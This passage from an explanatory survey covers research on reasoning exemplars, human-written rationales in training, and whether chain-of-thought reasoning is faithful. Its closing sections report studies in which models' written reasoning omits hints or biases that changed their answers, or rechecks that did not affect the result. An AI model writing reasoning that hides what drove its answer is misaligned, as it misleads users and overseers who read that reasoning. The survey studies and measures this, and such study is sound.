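*From Harm to Help* gives figures, though for smaller models. For each new question, the researchers picked similar exemplars from a large collection of R1's solutions. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1–5% and three by 4–8%.

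Besides the copying already described, another cause was that the models failed to adapt useful methods. In one case, the exemplar solved a seating problem by listing the forbidden pairs of neighbours. The new problem forbade choosing three chairs in a row, so the model should have listed triplets, but it ruled out every pair of adjacent chairs.

The exemplars did contain useful ideas, however. The paper's remedy has the model compare the exemplar with the new question, write down which ideas carry over, and then solve the question without the exemplar. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%, though o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points.

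Length may cause some of the harm, since examples written by reasoning models can run to thousands of words. In one test from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with longer, retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, so that the prompt was no longer than the original, restored accuracy.

DeepSeek's claim that examples in the prompt consistently worsen R1's performance also has at least one clear exception. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The boundaries between levels are a convention, so a model can't work them out through more reasoning.

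The advice is also nearly two years old. More recently, Yandex's Alice AI team reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that the quality and length of reasoning exemplars can both substantially change the scores of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The team found that longer reasoning generally helped on a set of 500 MATH problems. For harder problems, they leave exemplars out because these examples can limit how long the model reasons.

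Their results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, show how much base models differ. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Base model | Total parameters | One exemplar with reasoning | No exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 38.1% | Close to zero |

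The two columns come from different sampling settings, so the smaller gaps between them mean little. But the largest model in the table depended most on an exemplar, which again suggests that training matters more than size.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested the instruction "Think step by step" rather than exemplars. Eight models answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times under each condition. Compared with a request to answer directly, the instruction raised the average accuracy of two non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The reasoning models also took 20–80% longer to respond.

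Asking a model to reason in steps can also make it less reliable, which average scores may not show. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2% with this instruction, because reasoning in steps sometimes made it wrongly answer questions it could otherwise answer reliably. Meincke and colleagues also found that many models reason in steps without being asked. This explains why asking for steps now adds little, but it doesn't show whether a worked example of an unfamiliar method would help.

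### Explanations aimed at a model's mistakes

Human writing may be more useful when it addresses what a particular model gets wrong. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, built a method on this idea:

1. **Find typical errors.** The model answers a set of training questions. A program groups its wrong answers, using the model's own internal representation of them, and picks the most typical one from each group.
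2. **Explain them.** A person writes down what went wrong and adds it to the prompt. If the model still fails, the person revises the explanation, and after several failures moves on to a similar error.
3. **Summarise.** GPT-4o mini turns the explanations, between 4 and 11 of them, into 50 candidate summaries.
4. **Choose.** The method keeps the summary whose effect on the model's internal state is closest to that of the explanations, and puts it in front of every new question.

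In one example, 12 of the 88 dogs in a park are running, "half of them" are playing with toys and "a fourth of them" are barking. The model took half and a quarter of the 12 running dogs and concluded that 67 dogs were doing nothing. After the annotator explained that "them" meant all 88 dogs, the model gave the expected answer, 10.

The table shows the average score change in points across 11 models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The baseline is a request to reason step by step. CounterBench contains questions about what would have happened in chains of invented causes, such as "Blorn causes Fizo". ReasonIF measures whether the reasoning obeys a rule, such as using only capital letters.

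| Addition to the prompt | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEx summary | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| One similar question with the model's own correct solution | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |
| Summary of unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions, without explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

FLEx helped least on GSM8K, the most familiar of the three tests, where a single exemplar did better than FLEx on average. Its largest gain was on ReasonIF, which doesn't score the answer. One annotator there explained that the capital-letters rule also applied to algebraic symbols, which is useful for understanding the test but has little to do with reasoning.

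Answer format may also explain some of the gains in small models, because an answer without the required tags counted as wrong. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 21.3% on CounterBench before FLEx and 42.6% after. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so both scores are below what guessing would achieve, and many of the model's wrong answers were probably formatting failures. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the gain in Gemma 3 12B, which rose from 68.7% to 84.9%.

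Avsian and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the explanations, but their comparison can't separate the effect of human writing from that of checking, because the human explanations had passed a test on the model and the machine-written ones had not. The model also sees a summary of the human explanations, not their text, when it answers new questions. When the researchers used the full explanations instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.0 points. FLEx is therefore better evidence for the value of human error diagnosis than for the value of well-written human prose.

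Annotators don't always have to redo their work for each new model. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B summaries based on ten other models' mistakes, and nine of the summaries improved its CounterBench score, by up to 6.7 points. The summary based on Qwen2.5-7B's own mistakes improved it by 8.1 points.

### Tasks the model does not already know

If strong models gain little from exemplars because they can already do school maths, exemplars should still help them on less familiar problems. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* allows a rough check because it includes Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that showed no reliable gain from exemplars on maths. The table gives accuracy on the hardest logic problems in ProverQA, a set of computer-generated puzzles. The exemplars include written reasoning.

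| Model | No exemplars | Eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Exemplars raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 16 points, so their lack of effect on its maths accuracy did not extend to all tasks. Some of the gain may come from getting the model to reason at all, as in the earlier experiments. The newer and larger models started from much higher scores, and exemplars changed their accuracy far less. This kind of logic may now be as familiar to them as school maths.

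Tests on frontier models give mixed results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would do better. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 61.1% without examples and 60.4% with three. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash two examples for each of 18 tasks about physical fields, and its score improved on six tasks, fell on eight and stayed the same on four. *Absurd World* (2026) tested an updated R1 on puzzles that alter the rules of everyday situations. R1 had a perfect score without examples, so adding them could not improve it, and its score fell to between 88% and 98%.

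*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports large gains for three closed models on an invented task about positions in a network of words. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80%. The examples contained only answers, and the researchers told the models not to explain their answers, so the result doesn't show whether examples would still help a model that was free to reason.

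Good exemplars can't make up for every gap in what a model knows. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model with 5 billion parameters whose training material stopped at about fifth-grade level. Using handwritten step-by-step solutions as exemplars brought modest gains on maths covered in its training and none on more advanced topics, although it changed the style of the model's answers.

Stronger models are therefore still sensitive to exemplars, but not on every unfamiliar task. Exemplars help most when the model has the necessary skills but lacks something the prompt can supply, such as the rule for a base-9 sum or the boundary between two levels of sentiment. They help little when the model can already do the task or when the task is beyond it. In either case, they can still do harm through their style, their length, or a misleading resemblance to the question.

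There is little evidence on how much the quality of the reasoning matters when exemplars do help the newest models. The frontier tests above compare prompts with examples to prompts without them. None compares well-written rationales with poor ones on a task that a reasoning model has to learn from the prompt.

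## Human-written steps used as training data

Writing rationales takes far longer for training than for a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the rationale and answer supplied for each question, and the training sets have usually had thousands of examples. At eight rationales an hour, writing 10,000 would take 1,250 hours. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, collected 10,000 for a single task, using eight professional annotators and two financial experts who checked the work.

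Errors are also harder to avoid at this scale. About 97% of the annotations were accurate before the experts checked them. At that rate, a prompt with eight rationales has a 78% chance of containing no errors, while a set of 10,000 contains about 300 inaccurate ones. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) mentions two other drawbacks of human-written reasoning: it differs from what the model would produce itself, and it can't show the model how to solve problems that people can't solve.

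### Wrong rationales followed by reinforcement learning

Pang and colleagues tested how many of those rationales were needed and whether they had to be correct. The task was to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. For example, a table in the annual report of BHP, a mining company, lists 1,257,674 treasury shares for 2024, and a paragraph gives the same number for "the group" on 30 June 2024. Every rationale follows the same steps: find each number, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, and decide.

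The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the rationales, then used reinforcement learning on 100,000 questions that had answers but no rationales. In this second stage, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and training made the successful ones more likely. The table gives average results on annual reports and share prospectuses. F1 combines the share of the model's claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches it finds.

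| Rationales in the first stage | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No | 79.2% | 57.6 |
| None | Yes | 88.1% | 74.3 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 90.3% | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 89.8% | 77.2 |
| 1,000, of which 25% wrong | Yes | 90.0% | 77.7 |

The model trained on the set with wrong rationales scored only 0.7 F1 points below the model trained on the full set. It scored 0.5 points above the model trained on the 1,000 correct rationales, but that difference is probably due to chance. Pang and colleagues conclude that the pattern of the reasoning matters more than the quantity or quality of the rationales.

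They use "pattern" to mean a fixed procedure that solves every instance of a task, so that only the facts and numbers change. They claim the result for tasks that have one, such as sorting texts into defined categories, checking claims and extracting data from documents. They exclude varied maths problems, programming contests and planning, where each problem may need its own method.

The losses look larger when compared with the gain from the rationales. Reinforcement learning alone reached 74.3, so the 10,000 rationales added only 4.1 points. Cutting them to 1,000 reduced that gain by 1.2 points, or 29%.

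The experiment also can't show that the pattern is what matters, because the researchers trained no model on rationales that broke it. They had GPT-4.1 write the wrong rationales and told it to make each response incorrect and reverse the yes-or-no answer. They say the pattern stayed the same, but they didn't tell GPT-4.1 to keep it.

After the supervised stage alone, F1 on the annual reports was 59.4 with 10,000 rationales and 49.1 with 1,000. Making a quarter of the rationales wrong lowered F1 by about 2 points. After reinforcement learning, both differences were less than one point.

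*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) reports a similar recovery on school maths, which is outside the range of tasks Pang's group had in mind. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of GSM8K's solutions. One version was correct, and the rest had errors in 10% to 100% of their solutions. The errors imitated common mistakes by models, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried through to later steps.

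Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 43.6% of questions in two attempts when trained on correct solutions, but an average of 13.8% when every training solution was corrupted. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 60% regardless of which solutions it was first trained on.

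The model still needed some supervised training, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0%. Adding supervised training on just eight invented sums with wrong totals, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised this to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues think that the supervised stage mainly teaches the layout of an answer, while reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They suspect that training on thousands of detailed solutions makes the model less likely to explore other methods. They tested only one small model and one dataset, so larger models may behave differently.

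### Tasks on which rationales lower accuracy

Training on correct rationales can still lower a model's accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales, using 20,000 examples per task. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. On QQP, the question-matching task where rationales in the prompt had also hurt PaLM, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and by 4.7 points after the researchers searched for better training settings.

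The content of the rationales seems to be responsible for the difference in accuracy. When the researchers replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length on three tasks, accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on answers alone. They also read 100 outputs in which the model trained on rationales was wrong and the model trained on answers alone was right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. In one case, the model's rationale was that a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference was about a company's decisions, and it labelled the story "business" instead of the expected "science and technology".

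Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the N questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of questions in group b. A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of zero. Compared with training on answers alone, rationales reduced this error on 12 of the 18 tasks. On GSM8K it fell from 0.581 to 0.037, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58 percentage points to about 4. On QQP, where accuracy fell, calibration also got slightly worse.

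Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to the difficulty of the task. Their fitted formula is printed with a plus sign, which would mean that rationales always help. With the minus sign that their results require, it is

change in accuracy = 0.67 − 0.80 × accuracy when trained on answers alone

This predicts that rationales stop helping once the model scores about 84% without them. The relationship is partly built into the calculation, since a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. Still, it is a useful warning against paying people to write rationales for tasks a model can learn from answers alone.

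### Where better rationales helped

*LIMO* (2025) graded solutions to the same 500 maths problems on a five-level scale, then trained models on them. The best solutions were well organised, explained the important steps and included checks of the work, while the worst only listed basic steps. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME 2024 competition than those trained on the worst, and 12 points higher on a set of 500 MATH problems.

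This is good evidence that quality matters, because the grades didn't depend on the models' scores. But the grades partly reflect length. Models trained on the lowest grade wrote 230 tokens per answer on average, compared with 5,290 for the highest. Length can't explain the whole difference in accuracy, since models trained on the middle grade were less accurate than those trained on the highest, though their answers were almost as long.

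Careful human writing may lack the qualities that help a model. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025), former maths competitors wrote detailed solutions to 50 hard problems. They then revised the solutions three times, first adding labelled false starts, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems.

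| 50 training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human, first version | 5.5% |
| Human, fourth version | 4.5% |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a model | 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions |
| By QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 19.3% |
| By QwQ-32B-Preview, all with wrong answers | 21.2% |

The revisions didn't help, and the human solutions were nearly as long as the machine-written ones. Deleting common phrases such as "but wait" from the reasoning model's solutions also made little difference, at 18.7%. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made their solutions harder to learn from. This explanation fits the improvement after a model edited the solutions, but the researchers didn't test solutions written by a single person.

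In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered 4,618 such solutions, also written by QwQ-32B-Preview, to find which properties make them useful. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. Retained gain here is the share of the improvement over the untrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that remains after the alteration.

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Retained gain |
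|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 0% |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | −563% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% | −6% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% | −75% |

In the last two rows, the final write-up of each solution stayed intact, so a clean explanation could not replace the reasoning that led to it. Wrong answers reduced the gain by a third, so Li and colleagues go too far in saying that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Still, it is striking that two thirds of the gain remained. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers the plausible explanation that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps for the model to learn from.

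### Training with few human rationales or none

One way to reduce the writing is to let the model produce most of its own training data. *STaR* (2022) introduced an influential version of this, which works in a loop:

1. The model sees a few exemplars with rationales and solves a large set of questions.
2. The method keeps the rationales that reach the right answer.
3. For questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale that leads to it.
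4. Fine-tuning on both kinds of rationale improves the model, and the loop starts again.

People still supply the first few rationales and an answer to every question. The third step is also risky because a model that knows the answer can justify it without solving the problem. For this reason, Pang's group withheld the answers when they had a larger model write rationales. They gave it a description of the procedure and two handwritten exemplars. On the annual reports, 1,000 of its rationales led to an F1 of 83.6 after reinforcement learning, compared with 83.2 for 10,000 human ones.

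DeepSeek removed the supervised stage entirely for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules reward correct answers and the required format. The training signal for each attempt is

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Ignoring the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are right and each gets a reward of 1, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, whatever reasoning they contain. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and training favors none of them, so the model must already be able to solve some of the questions to learn this way. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

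R1-Zero's success still depended on human reasoning. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of maths and code, and DeepSeek credits this training with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions. That may be why R1-Zero didn't need a supervised stage, while Misra's much smaller model did.

| Method | Human-written rationales | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
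| Supervised fine-tuning on human rationales | Usually thousands | Questions and answers |
| STaR | A few | Questions and answers |
| Pang's machine-written rationales | Two per task | A description of the procedure, questions and answers |
| R1-Zero | None after pre-training | Questions, answers or software tests, reward rules, an output template |

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. The first model trained this way followed instructions better, but its AIME score was only 59.0% until further training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek still used human-annotated data for tasks such as writing, where no rule can reliably score the output.

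### From training back to prompts

The same rationales can have very different effects in training and in a prompt. Du's group used 20 solutions by the reasoning model in both ways. Qwen2.5-32B scored 17.1% after fine-tuning on them, but 5.4% with them as exemplars in its prompt. The solutions total roughly 70,000 tokens, so the length of the prompt may explain part of the difference.

Tolerance of errors in training data doesn't carry over to prompting either. Reinforcement learning can correct a bad start by rewarding right answers over thousands of questions, but a prompt gets no such correction. The 0.7-point loss in Pang's experiment therefore doesn't show that a prompt with 25% wrong rationales would have an equally small loss. Results from before reinforcement learning are more comparable to prompting, and in those, errors did lower accuracy. Even those results come from training sets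 in which scattered mistakes can average out, which is less likely among a prompt's eight exemplars.

Training studies are more informative about which properties of a rationale a model can learn from. Disordered steps did more harm than wrong answers in Li's training sets, much as disorder did more harm than invalid logic in Wang's prompts. Training studies can also suggest which tasks benefit from written reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer their test questions with and without rationales, accuracy on some tasks was again lower with rationales. Difficulty, measured by accuracy without rationales, predicted the benefit less well than it had in training, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.93.

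## Whether the reasoning a prompt elicits can be trusted

Most of the experiments so far measured how often the model's final answer was right. Readers may also want to know whether the reasoning steps are correct and whether they determined the answer. A model can reach the right answer through incorrect steps, or write correct steps that had little to do with its answer. Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

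### Right answers with faulty steps

Wei and colleagues checked the reasoning in 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions, chosen at random from those with correct answers. They report in the main text that two solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence, but count only one in the appendix. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and answered 12 without subtracting anything from 36, which was correct only because all three groups are the same size.

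The appendix lists five more solutions as having only minor imperfections, which is a lenient standard. One writes the subtraction of a third of 60 as "60 - 1/3 = 40". Another has party guests eating 14 pieces of pie and leaving 26, when they ate 26 and left 14. A strict marker would fail more than one or two of the 50 solutions, but most of the reasoning was sound. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, apart from a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step.

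This result applies to problems where the model has to produce a number, which is hard to get right by luck. Wei and colleagues warn that lucky answers are much more likely in multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, and they left it to others to check the reasoning on those tasks. On AQuA, which has five options per question, LaMDA scored 20.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. That is about what guessing would score, so many of its correct answers may have been luck. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were also far more common on Lee and Hockenmaier's olympiad-level problems.

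### Explanations that don't fit the text or the answer

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) examined explanations of answers about a given text. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the text, and consistent if the answer followed from the explanation.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote in one non-factual explanation that a manga series had 64 chapters, but the passage gave 24 volumes for that series and 64 for a different one. In an inconsistent explanation, the model correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man.

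The researchers also invented a very simple task. The text consists of short statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the question is who hangs out with a student. A good explanation only has to repeat the two relevant statements. The table gives results for models that wrote the explanation before the answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
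|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |

Even text-davinci-002 wrote explanations that didn't support its answer about 15% of the time.

A flawed explanation can help to catch a wrong answer, even if it played no part in producing that answer. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. But on 89.6% of the questions, a right answer came with a factual explanation or a wrong answer came with a non-factual one. Ye and Durrett therefore rejected answers with non-factual explanations and moved on to the model's next candidate, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. They warn that without such a check, users may believe wrong answers because the explanations look convincing.

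### An influence the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They reordered the options in a few-shot prompt so that the correct answer to every exemplar was "(A)" (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose "(A)" on new questions, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. When the bias led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

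The fault in such a prompt is in the pattern across its exemplars. Each exemplar can be correct and well explained, so an annotator who checks them one at a time will miss it. Wei and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their coin-flip prompts. Annotators can avoid the most obvious pattern by varying the position of the correct option, but they can't rule out every accidental one.

### Changing the steps to see whether the answer changes

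One of Wei's experiments gives some evidence that the written steps matter. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.1% when the exemplars put the rationale after the answer and 6.4% when they had a row of dots instead of a rationale. Both scores are about the same as with standard prompting and less than half the score with ordinary rationales. The improvement therefore depended on real steps before the answer. But these scores are averages over the whole test, so they don't show whether a particular answer came from the steps above it.

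*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests that alter the reasoning a model has written, and illustrates them with the question of what 5! equals.

| Test | Alteration | Result that would suggest unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after "5! = 1×2×3×4×5" and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the later steps weren't needed |
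| Adding a mistake | Replace 120 with 100 and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring its steps |
| Paraphrasing | Write "1 times 2 times 3" and so on | Accuracy falls, so the original wording may have carried hidden information |
| Filler | Replace all the reasoning with dots | Accuracy is still better than with no reasoning, so the model may be using the extra computation for steps it doesn't show |

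The researchers applied the tests to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant, using eight multiple-choice tasks. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy and filler didn't improve it, so neither hidden information nor extra computation seems to explain the benefit of reasoning.

The results of the other two tests varied widely from task to task. To summarise them, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake, then measured the area above the curve. A score of zero means the alteration never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

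| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (cut short) | Dependence (mistake added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning steps can evidently affect an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the steps influenced many of the model's answers but raised accuracy by only about a point. On ARC Easy, the model could answer without the steps and mostly gave the same answer however the steps were altered.

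Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models' reasoning is less faithful on most of these tasks. But a model that can do a sum without writing it out may still describe the method correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that reasoning produced after the fact can be faithful. They had no independent way to check how the models reached their answers.

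When a model gives the same answer despite a mistake inserted into its reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by removing the question and leaving only the corrupted reasoning. Models, especially larger ones, could still reach the right answer, so they hadn't ignored the reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

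A changed answer can be misleading too, as Garcia (2026) showed in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B finished GSM8K solutions and put errors into the last third of each, which lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the sentence stating the final answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by just 4 points, because the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. In another test, the solutions had correct steps but ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

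This problem could also affect early answering. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in its last few steps, so cutting those steps removes the answer along with the reasoning.

### People correcting the steps

Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, had people correct a model's steps instead of damaging them. For each question, text-davinci-002 wrote five solutions. The researchers measured how much the answers disagreed, using

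disagreement = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the solutions that gave a particular answer. If all five agree, the result is zero. People then checked the 40% of questions with the most disagreement. They could change, delete or add a step in the most probable solution, and the model answered again with the corrected steps in front of it.

| Correction | Model's step | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
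| Change | 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 303 | 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 383 |
| Delete | He buys 9 Skittles, so he has 8 − 9 = −1 oranges. | – |
| Add | There are 47 more oaks than willows. | The same, followed by: There are 36 willows and 47 oaks, so there are 47 − 36 = 11 more oaks. |

The next table compares accuracy before and after the corrections with a simple vote over five solutions, which needs no human work.

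| Task | One solution | Vote over five | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| SVAMP | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| StrategyQA | 60.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% |
| Joining last letters | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% |
| Coin flips | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% |

The corrections helped greatly on last-letter concatenation, modestly on maths and hardly at all on commonsense questions. Voting did better than the corrections on four of the six tasks.

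These results show that the model used the written steps when it answered again, but not that its original steps had caused its original mistakes. In all three examples above, the corrected text contains the final answer, so the model only had to repeat it, much like the models in Garcia's tests. Part of the gain also comes from people solving the problem for the model.

### Reasoning models

Recent tests of faithfulness often put a hint in the question, such as a remark that the answer is C. Researchers then count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed its answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

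*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

The text a user sees may be much less informative than the full reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

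It isn't clear whether training a model to reason makes its stated reasoning more faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

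*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against using hints as the test, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is reasonable, since any readable account leaves something out. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning needn't describe every internal computation, but they expect it to include the important causes, and a hint that changed the answer is surely one of them. They also point out that a high rate of mentioning the hint proves little, because a model can mention it and still misdescribe everything else.

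Models can write misleading reasoning even when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that frontier models often seemed biased by how a question was phrased, and then wrote reasoning to justify the biased answer. The paper reports several signs that the models weren't just recalling facts inconsistently.

Other studies track the probability a model assigns to each answer as it reasons. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 89% throughout its 15 steps. Its written calculation came to 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, so someone reading only the calculation would have expected a different answer. Checking only the chosen option would not have revealed the error.

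Some parts of a model's reasoning affect its answer more than others. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point at which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settled on an answer, then corrupted 20% of the text before or after it. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the corrupted text came before that point and in 95% when it came after. The later text often included passages where the model appeared to recheck its answer, but these had little or no effect on the result. This is a good reason not to treat such passages as proof of a real check, even though readers may find them especially reassuring.

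### What better exemplars can do for trust

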